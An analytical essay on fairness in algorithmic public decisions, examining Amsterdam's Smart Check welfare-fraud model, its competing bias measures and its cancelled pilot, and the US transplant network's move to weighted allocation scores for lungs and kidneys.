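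An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government software, one employee would then check whether the case deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The model was therefore built to predict the past judgments of city staff, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that the model could repeat any ethnic bias in those judgments.

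In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

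The city then ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which deployers rarely do. Their errors showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Four ways to count the same errors

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on each.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who is worse off |
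|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group (statistical parity compares these) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the blameless (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

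"Blameless" here means only that staff did not think the case worth investigating. The published figures are enough to work out how many people in each group that covers. The last two rows count the same wrongly flagged people, first against the whole group and then against its blameless members. Dividing one by the other gives the blameless share:

$$\frac{17.68}{43.88} \approx 0.403 \ \text{(non-Dutch)} \qquad \frac{13.70}{25.86} \approx 0.530 \ \text{(Dutch)}$$

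About 60 per cent of the non-Dutch cases were labelled "worth investigating", compared with about 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. We can use those rates to work out what happened to 1,000 people from each group.

| Out of 1,000 people | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, blameless | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, blameless | 226 | 393 |

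The model wrongly flagged 177 non-Dutch people and 137 Dutch people. These errors made up 33% of the 531 flags on non-Dutch people and 40% of the 346 flags on Dutch people, so a flag was somewhat weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant. The non-Dutch share was lower because the model also flagged many non-Dutch people whose cases did carry the label. But the model flagged 44% of the 403 blameless non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% of the 530 blameless Dutch applicants, so a blameless applicant ran a much higher risk of being flagged if they weren't Dutch.

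The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so the groups should bear that burden equally. They thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups. This is a sensible argument for counting false positives, but it supports using the false positive rate more than the false positive share. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to the Dutch figure of 13.7 per cent, blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have faced a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for blameless Dutch applicants. This is because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were blameless.

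All four measures also depend on the labels. The rates of 60 and 47 per cent are far above any reported for applicants in general, and are closer to the training data, in which more than half the cases carried the label. If staff had been too quick to label non-Dutch cases, the figures would make the model look better than it was. If one in ten of the 354 non-Dutch people whom the model seemed to flag correctly were in fact blameless, the false discovery rate for that group would rise from 33 to 40 per cent, and the two groups would be level on the only measure on which Dutch applicants did worse.

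Amsterdam gave reasons for its choice of measure, but Ricky Mouser, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA, that AI researchers spend little time deciding which measures to use. Pressed for time, they look up the most popular papers and try to beat the results on the same measures. A measure can catch on for what Mouser calls "socially random" reasons, such as being easy to calculate or coming with an interesting dataset, which have little to do with whether it captures fairness. By the time ethicists or regulators get involved, a few standard measures have already framed the discussion, and steady improvement on them can be mistaken for moral agreement. Mouser bases this argument on observing the field and doesn't count which measures spread or why. But it fits the four measures Amsterdam chose from, which all count flags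 and errors and don't measure how much an investigation harms the person investigated.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Two papers from 2016 explain why the city could not have closed every gap. Both respond to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

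Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be true. Let $p$ be the share of a group that really reoffends (or, in Amsterdam, really is worth investigating). Let PPV be the share of flags that are right, which is one minus the false discovery rate. Let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of real cases that the tool misses. The tool then correctly flags $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, and these fall on the $1-p$ of the group who are blameless. So the false positive rate is

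$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If flags are equally reliable in two groups but sometimes wrong, and $p$ differs between the groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so a score whose flags were equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

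In Amsterdam, $p/(1-p)$ was about 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. Even if flags had been equally reliable in both groups and the model had missed the same share of real cases in each, blameless non-Dutch applicants would have been 1.67 times as likely to be flagged as blameless Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was 1.70.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than flags. They set out three conditions:

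- Within each group, a score means what it appears to mean, so that of the people who score 0.3, about 30 per cent are real cases.
- People who are not real cases have the same average score in both groups.
- People who are real cases have the same average score in both groups.

A method can satisfy all three conditions only if the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have the same underlying rate of real cases. Similarly, a method can come close to satisfying all three only if the situation is close to one of those two exceptions. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

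These theorems rule out equality on several measures at once, but they don't imply that every step towards equality on one measure is a step away from it on the others. People often overlook this limit. Lighthouse Reports, for instance, compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

The trade-off isn't automatic, as a counterexample built from Amsterdam's own figures shows. Suppose officials had cancelled some of the original model's flags at random until 27 per cent of each group was still flagged. The false positive rates would be 22.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 20.2 per cent for Dutch ones, so that gap would shrink from 18 points to 2. The gap in false positive share would fall from 4 points to less than 2, and the gap in missed cases from 15 points to 5. Cancelling flags at random doesn't affect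 how often the remaining ones are wrong, so the gap in the false discovery rate would stay the same. No gap would widen. It would still be a poor policy, because the city would miss more cases in both groups and staff would have to use nationality to decide whose flag to cancel, which might well be illegal.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, make the more practical point that hardly anyone needs exact equality. Depending on the use, a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be acceptable. They calculated which combinations of error rates are possible when small gaps are allowed, and tested the idea on five real datasets. Even when underlying rates differed moderately between groups, many models could come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and the reliability of flags at once. This was often easier when the deployer could act on only a small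 number of people. The finding doesn't contradict the approximate theorem, which doesn't specify how close counts as near. Someone still has to make the value choice of how big a gap to tolerate.

### Reweighting

The Smart Check team knew the project could not continue with the bias in the first model, and tried to remove it by reweighting the training data. Among cases worth investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among blameless cases, it did the reverse. This weakens the link in the data between nationality and the label, so inputs that correlate with nationality are less useful to the model.

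Reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of false positives, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, so Amsterdam faced a trade-off between measures, even though no theorem guaranteed one. The team had not tried to correct any other kind of bias. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model was more likely to flag blameless full-time parents than other blameless people, and that reweighting made this worse. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

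Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. He also warned that the city would struggle to detect bias in such small groups.

Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology, who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, has a related criticism. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts describes the common practice of telling software to perform as well as it can while selecting, say, equal numbers of men and women. Weerts says there are "a billion ways" to do that, and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers. Fairness methods can measure a difference between groups, but can't determine whether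 there is a good reason for it or how it affects the people it disadvantages. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations, including government bodies and NGOs, have since written joint, non-binding guidance on using these methods in profiling algorithms.

### The pilot

The live pilot probably began in April 2023, the date given in both the city's Algorithm Register entry and Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research platform. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials had planned to start in March, while Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August. June may be when the model began screening every new application, the stage that Lighthouse Reports describes. The pilot ended in August, after the model had scored nearly 1,600 applications.

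According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding the right ones. Its bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of benefit recipients. If that were the only difference, a score of 0.56 would mean much less in the real world than in training. Taking the training share as one half, the odds would be

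$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

which is a probability of about 9 per cent. By the threshold rule, flagging people at 9 per cent treats a missed case as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which is hardly what officials said they wanted. Lighthouse Reports also thought the threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have solved this problem.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If there were equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men, it would have wrongly flagged 22 per cent more women than men. But a fair coin tossed 80 times will often split at least that unevenly. If several hundred people had been wrongly flagged, with the same percentage difference, chance would be a much less convincing explanation.

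The city's own evaluation, as Openresearch Amsterdam summarises it, was more favourable. It found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The two verdicts on performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with. If so, neither verdict on how the model compared with caseworkers deserves much confidence. The evaluation's findings on bias are closer to the journalists' than they appear. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot and wanted about another year of testing, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

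In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. His announcement establishes the date, although some later accounts give others, such as autumn 2024 in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 euros for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

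### Who decided

The welfare department made the earliest and largest choices when it decided to automate the screening and to aim for fewer and better investigations. It worked within limits the city had not set. A city spokesperson told the journalists that the national welfare system creates distrust and "obliges municipalities to punish". The project team turned the department's aims into a label, a list of inputs and a threshold. City officials chose the false positive share as the measure of fairness, and the team decided to correct only for nationality.

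Several reviewers approved the project, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, but De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end it. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned whether it is legitimate to judge people by data about the past behaviour of others.

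The most important objection came from the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare. Officials presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021 and answered its questions at further meetings. In March 2022, two months before the test on recent applications, the council asked the city to stop. It argued that using age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

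The city followed part of this advice by cutting the number of inputs and removing age, but it carried on with the system. So the council had some influence over how the system worked but none over whether it should exist, which was the question it had answered. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024.

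The elected city council had even less say before the pilot. Its members learned about Smart Check in March 2023, years after work began and in the month officials had chosen for the launch. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought all the protocols hid political questions the city had never debated, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

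Groot Wassink had the authority to end the pilot and did so alone. The council discussed the system properly only after that. Two parties asked for a technical session on how the model worked, and on 17 April 2024 council members agreed with the decision to stop.

### What claimants and other people want

De Koning attributed the Participation Council's opposition to emotion and fear of another scandal. A later study, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), suggests that people who don't claim benefits tend to misjudge what claimants think about AI. The researchers asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for a faster decision, and also had some participants guess how the other group would answer.

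The American survey had 987 participants, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, of whom 20 per cent claimed benefits. Each saw 36 comparisons between a public servant, who would take eight weeks, and an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, people would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants' answers were 5.9 points less favourable to AI than other people's. Among participants asked to guess the other group's answers, non-claimants guessed 6.4 points too high and claimants 4.8 points too low.

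The British survey had 1,462 participants, about half of them claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Participants could earn money for accurate guesses about the other group. Claimants were again less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by 5.7 points. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing a current claimant made no detectable difference. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, participants slightly preferred the public servant. Telling them that they could appeal to a human did not significantly change their preferences.

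In a third study, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Both groups cared about accuracy to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) presents this research alongside Smart Check and quotes Dong's warning against assuming that "the average opinion represents the reality of all stakeholders". The research applies only loosely to Amsterdam, because the surveys were about AI programs that decide claims quickly, while Smart Check chose whom to investigate and nobody promoted it mainly as a way to save claimants time. The differences are also modest, at about 6 points on a scale of 100, but they appeared in both countries, and financial incentives did not eliminate the non-claimants' error. Most voters and officials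 don't claim welfare, so the finding is a good reason to ask claimants directly, as Amsterdam did, and to be wary of explaining away their answers.

### Should software meet a higher standard than caseworkers?

Stopping the pilot returned screening to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own test had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision", because many of the faults that critics found in the model also exist in the caseworkers' process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Chouldechova, writing about courts, similarly argued against giving up data-driven tools because of bad headlines, since such tools tend to be more accurate than professional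 judgment.

These replies work well against the objection that the model might discriminate, but less well against the Participation Council's other points. Its members had never defended the caseworkers. When the journalists raised the existing discrimination with Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, van der Vliet answered, "Yes. But we have always said that." A caseworker's bias also doesn't make it more proportionate to run every applicant's data through a model. The proportionality objection has its own weakness, because the 3 per cent figure counts fraud, and the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. The number of such mistakes and the amount of debt the software would have prevented matter more to the argument than the fraud rate.

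There are reasons to hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers in some respects. A faulty model applies the same fault to every applicant in the city, while caseworkers differ from each other and applicants can argue with them. Henk Kroon, who helps claimants at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". It also seems fair to expect whoever proposes a new system to show that it improves on the old one. But the city could test the model on a year of applications without harming anyone and change its behaviour in one round of retraining, which nobody can do with a department of caseworkers. Without the project, the city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

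According to Openresearch Amsterdam, the alderman stopped the work because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Nobody could meet that standard. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that when groups differ in their underlying rates and prediction is imperfect, any method of scoring people, including a caseworker's, is unfair by some reasonable measure. If a city requires certainty from software but sets no standard for its staff, it will always favour the staff, however badly they perform.

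A better test is whether the model treats applicants better than caseworkers do when both assess the same applications, judged by measures chosen in advance. Smart Check had not passed that test before it ended. According to the journalists, more people faced investigation, and the evidence on bias ranged from inconclusive to unfavorable. That was enough reason to stop using it on real claimants, but not to leave the old process unchanged. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

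## Organ allocation in the United States: weighing patients against each other

Amsterdam consulted welfare claimants about a system its officials had already planned. The US transplant network went further by asking patients, doctors and the public how much each reason for giving someone an organ should count. Their answers informed the formula that now ranks people waiting for a lung.

According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), about 100,000 Americans are on the transplant waiting list at any time, most of them for a kidney; hospitals performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025. When a donor dies, a regional organ procurement organisation enters details of the usable organs into a national computer system, which lists possible recipients in order of priority. The organisation offers each organ to the first patient's hospital. If the doctors there turn it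 down, the organisation offers it to the next patient's hospital.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the order in which patients are offered donated organs. Congress provided for the network in a 1984 law, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. A single non-profit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the network for more than 35 years.

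### From categories to a score

The network used to sort candidates for every organ into classes, and the kidney rules still work this way. Larkin and White set out the order in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. For the best fifth of kidneys, the list begins with patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's organ. Next come three groups within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital: people who once donated an organ themselves, then children, then patients who are running out of ways to have dialysis. A kidney can therefore go to someone just inside that radius ahead of a patient just outside it who has waited far longer.

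In December 2018 the OPTN's Board of Directors voted to replace these hard boundaries with a score for every organ, an approach called continuous distribution. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys & Pancreata Request for Feedback* defines its parts. An attribute is a criterion, such as medical urgency. A rating scale converts a patient's medical data into a rating on that attribute, from 0 to 1. A weight is the attribute's share of the total. With weights $w$ and ratings $r$, the composite allocation score is

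$$\text{score} = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + \dots + w_nr_n$$

Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, lists five goals for the score:

- prevent deaths on the waiting list by putting the sickest patients first
- improve long-term survival after a transplant
- give more opportunities to patients who are medically hard to match
- give more opportunities to particular groups, such as children and past living donors
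- place organs efficiently, which favours patients near the donor hospital.

These goals often conflict. The sickest patient may not live long after a transplant, and the only suitable organ for a hard-to-match patient may be a thousand miles away.

Each organ has a committee that includes clinicians and patient representatives and normally drafts the policy. The public then comments on the draft, and the Board votes on it. Federal regulations known as the Final Rule limit what the committee and the Board can choose. Policies must rest on sound medical judgment and make the best use of donated organs, and they can't favour patients because of where they live, except to the extent that the other requirements make this necessary.

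Public argument can change the formula's purpose, as David Robinson shows in *Voices in the Code* (2022), a history of an earlier, roughly decade-long rewrite of the kidney rules. One early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many years of life a transplant would add, which favoured the young. Patients objected, and federal officials warned of age discrimination. The compromise that took effect in 2014 applies survival matching only to the best fifth of kidneys, which go first to the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival.

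### Comparing goals in pairs

To get weights for the new scores, the network used the analytic hierarchy process, a method developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. Participants compare two goals at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a participant considers urgency 3 times as important as survival and 5 times as important as proximity, and survival twice as important as proximity. One standard way to turn these answers into weights is to multiply each goal's comparisons together, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and take the cube root:

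$$\text{urgency: } \sqrt[3]{1\times 3\times 5}\approx 2.47 \qquad \text{survival: } \sqrt[3]{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1\times 2}\approx 0.87 \qquad \text{proximity: } \sqrt[3]{\tfrac{1}{5}\times \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1}\approx 0.46$$

Dividing each number by their total gives weights of about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. The answers are slightly inconsistent, because 3 times 2 would make urgency 6 times as important as proximity rather than 5. The method averages out such small conflicts.

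In a hypothetical case, patient A is very ill, and patient B is less ill but closer to the donor and likely to live longer with the organ.

| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Score with these weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Patient B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

A gets the organ under the participant's weights, and B gets it under equal weights. A smaller change would also reverse the order. If the participant had called urgency twice as important as survival, instead of three times, and given the same answers otherwise, B would have won by 0.66 to 0.64. Someone filling in the form can't see this, because its questions are about goals and it never shows A and B.

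Rating scales matter as much as the weights. If a committee drew the urgency scale so that B's condition rated 0.6 instead of 0.5, B would rank first, 0.71 to 0.68, with the original weights. The public exercises covered the weights, but committees drew the scales.

### The 2020 lung exercise

The lung exercise ran in August and September 2020. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people took part and spent an average of eight minutes on it, or about half a minute per comparison. Transplant hospital staff made up 44 per cent of participants and patients 31 per cent, which was higher than patients' usual share of public comments.

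For a baseline, the research firm RTI International estimated which weights would come closest to reproducing past match lists. The estimated weight for proximity was about 81 per cent. That weight was implicit in rules that gave great importance to distance zones, although nobody had chosen it.

The 81 per cent weight for proximity is based on comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a lung to travel in practice. An attribute's weight measures how much the score changes from one end of its scale to the other, so a longer scale produces a bigger weight. Over more realistic distances, proximity still outweighed every other factor, but its weight was much smaller.

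The table compares that baseline with the weights from the exercise and with the scores the network later adopted. The participants' column counts each of six groups equally. Alcorn prints 10 per cent for the committee's weight on hard-to-match patients, which would make that column add up to only 91. The table uses 19 instead, because the committee's reported split of 54 per cent for equity and 46 per cent for utility implies it.

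| Attribute | Old policy (estimated) | Lung Committee, 2020 | Participants, 2020 | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being a child | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Being hard to match | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donation | none | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
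| Proximity and efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Nearly every group ranked children's access in the top half, and efficiency usually came near the bottom. But staff of organ procurement organisations ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. They also valued efficiency more than any other group did, perhaps because placing organs is their job. Only hospital staff ranked urgency first.

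The sharpest disagreement was over how to weigh urgency against survival. The old lung score gave urgency two-thirds of the weight and survival one-third. When participants divided the weight between those two alone, hospital staff gave urgency 56 per cent. The general public gave it 36 per cent, nearly reversing the old balance.

The final 2023 score is closer to the participants' weights than to the committee's own. The line-by-line differences add up to 24 points from the participants' weights and 32 from the committee's. The committee's largest change was to raise the weight on survival from 10 per cent to 25. Participants had also complained that one year after the transplant was too short a period to judge survival by, and the final score uses five years. The committee also relied on simulations, so the exercise may not have caused these changes, but the result is what we would expect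 if members had listened to the participants.

### The kidney exercise and the problem of insiders

In early 2022, 431 people took part in a similar exercise for kidneys. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that participants compared eight types of patient. A medically urgent patient with no access to dialysis came first overall, and a patient a short drive from the donor hospital came last. One participant wrote that a past living donor "wins every time", and another thought urgency was "very prone to gaming".

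An objection to both exercises is that most participants were insiders. In the kidney exercise, about 90 per cent worked in transplantation, medicine or research, 10 per cent took part as patients, and 1 per cent were members of the public or others. Most of the patients in both exercises were transplant recipients or their relatives. People whose doctors never referred them for a transplant were unlikely to hear about the exercises.

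Both reports also present results that give each of the six groups equal weight. This gives patients more influence, but professionals still have two-thirds of the total because they make up four of the six groups. It also makes each answer from a very small group count for much more. In the kidney results, one group made up one per cent of the 431 respondents, so about four people counted as much as roughly 280 hospital staff.

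Insiders have relevant knowledge, such as how a long flight affects a lung. In the lung exercise, the groups' average answers were also similar on many of the comparisons, so a different mix of people might have changed little. But technical knowledge doesn't settle whether to save the sickest patient or the one who will live longest, and hospital staff and the public disagreed about that. Dong and colleagues found that other people misjudge what welfare claimants want, which is another reason not to let surgeons answer for patients.

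Alcorn warns that the exercise is not a public opinion survey and says the committee should read the comments alongside the numbers. That seems right. The results are decent evidence of what people in the field care about, but weak evidence that the American public chose the weights.

### Searching thousands of policies

Weights are hard to judge directly because few people can tell how a weight of 15 per cent would affect patients. From November 2022 to March 2023, the kidney and pancreas committees worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to try starting from the desired outcomes instead. Larkin and White describe how the researchers began with a simulator that estimates what would have happened to past donors and patients under different rules. They added machine learning so that the simulator could predict a policy's results almost instantly. Committee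 members then said which outcomes they wanted, and the tool searched tens of thousands of combinations of weights and rating scales for the best fit.

In general terms, a search like this looks for the weights $w$ that make

$$G\big(y(w)\big) \text{ as large as possible, while keeping } y_k(w) \le b_k \text{ for each limit } k$$

where $y(w)$ stands for the simulated outcomes, $G$ scores how good they are overall, and each $b_k$ is a limit on a bad outcome. The Kidney Committee wanted, among other things, no loss of access for patients with blood types O and B, and less travel, especially for lower-quality kidneys. It also required that racial, gender and geographic disparities be no worse than under current policy.

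Simulation revealed effects that could not be predicted from the weights alone. Reducing the weight on waiting time lowered simulated transplant rates for Black patients and for people who had spent more than five years on dialysis. The first draft of the blood-type scale would have helped type B patients only if it were given a very large weight, so the committee redrew the scale.

Weimer concludes that weights became "design features" in an optimisation exercise and were no longer mainly statements of values. That is right about the weights, but the choice of $G$ and the limits still depends on values. For example, requiring that racial disparities get no worse treats the present gap as tolerable. A stricter limit would have ruled out more policies, and no search can determine which limit is right.

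The tool makes these choices easier for its users to see, since "fewer transplants for type B patients" is much plainer than a change in a weight. But it also moves the choices further from the public. Hundreds of people compared goals in 2022, whereas the committees chose the target outcomes in their own meetings, with earlier public comments as one input. The search also helped little where members hadn't agreed on an aim. They couldn't settle how far to match long-lasting kidneys with patients likely to live longest, even after consulting the network's Ethics Committee, so they kept the existing rule. According to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023), they were still adjusting the policy with MIT that October.

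Larkin and White also point out a serious limit of the simulations, which assume hospitals will accept and refuse organs much as they did before, even though people may behave differently once the rules change.

### Correcting the lung score

The lung score replaced the old categories in March 2023. A review of early studies, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that transplant rates rose, waiting-list deaths fell, and short-term survival did not worsen. Access seems to have improved for women and short patients, who need small lungs.

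Patients with blood type O did less well. They can receive only type O lungs, which patients of any blood type can use, so they face more competition. In September 2023 the network changed the blood-type scale to give them more points. The change seems to have only partly fixed the problem, because the review still shows a disparity and the Lung Committee met again about type O patients' access in October 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

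The next change was much more contentious. Procurement organisations sometimes skip patients on the list, for example to place a lung before it becomes unusable. HRSA found that this had become more common after the new score began, and about 15 per cent of lungs were allocated out of list order in 2024. Under pressure from HRSA, the Board asked the Lung Committee to consider giving more weight to proximity, which would put fewer distant hospitals near the top of each list.

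The OPTN (2025) summary of the committee's 17 November 2025 meeting gives the simulation results. Raising the efficiency weight to 15 per cent, with a steeper penalty for distance, would cut typical travel by about 100 nautical miles. The first 25 places on the list would span 14 hospitals instead of 16. Waiting-list deaths would rise slightly, but within the margin of error. Access might get a little worse for the shortest patients, who already had the lowest transplant rates.

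All 12 members who voted recommended no change for now, because list-skipping had recently declined without a change. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine picked the 15 per cent option and three abstained. Three days later the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of its meeting. It took effect in May 2026, before any public comment period. Urgency now carries about 1.6 times as much weight as efficiency, down from 2.5 times.

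HRSA's best argument is that a published ranking does not protect patients if procurement organisations ignore it. Its representative told the committee that skipping had affected about 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list, and that the resulting lawsuits were diverting money from patients. HRSA also said that one reason for the new score was to let the network adjust it when problems arose.

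The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), in a letter that 17 other patient groups supported, objected that the network had overridden its experts and consulted no patients. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington later argued, in comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, that the change reversed the score's original purpose of making location matter less. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, opposed the change at first but later partly accepted it. He noted that the change leaves the medical factors in the same proportion to each other, and thought it might weaken the incentive to keep patients waiting until they are desperately ill.

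The case for changing the weights is stronger than the case for treating the change as an emergency. HRSA's own data showed list-skipping falling towards its level before the new score, so monitoring it for a few months first would probably have done little harm. HRSA expected to see results within about two months, but a representative of the registry that analyses transplant data warned that waiting-list deaths are too infrequent for small changes to show up that quickly. The plan to correct any harm afterwards therefore depends on a measure that could easily fail to detect it.

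The public eventually got a comment period, which closed on 3 July 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026). The change expires after 12 months unless the Board makes it permanent, amends it or replaces it.

### The race adjustment

A score ranks only the people already on the list. Many other decisions affect who gets an organ, including hospitals' choices about whom to list and which organs to accept. ABC News cites a large study that found a 16-fold difference between hospitals in how quickly a patient gets a kidney.

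Another such decision was built into a medical formula. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and for years the common equations raised the result for Black patients. One from 2009 multiplied it by about 1.16. Adults who are not on dialysis generally start to earn waiting time when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A White patient with an estimate of 18 would therefore have earned waiting time, but a Black patient with the same test result would not have, because the adjustment raised the estimate to about 20.9.

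In 2022 the OPTN banned race-based estimates, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black patients who had lost waiting time and apply to have it restored. In ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, Garimella, commenting on a 2026 study of the corrections, says they meaningfully increased access to transplants for people on the list. The gains for Black patients did not reduce transplants for others, though getting on the list remains hard. The growing number of donated kidneys may partly explain why other patients did not lose out, because with a fixed supply, moving one patient up the list moves another back.

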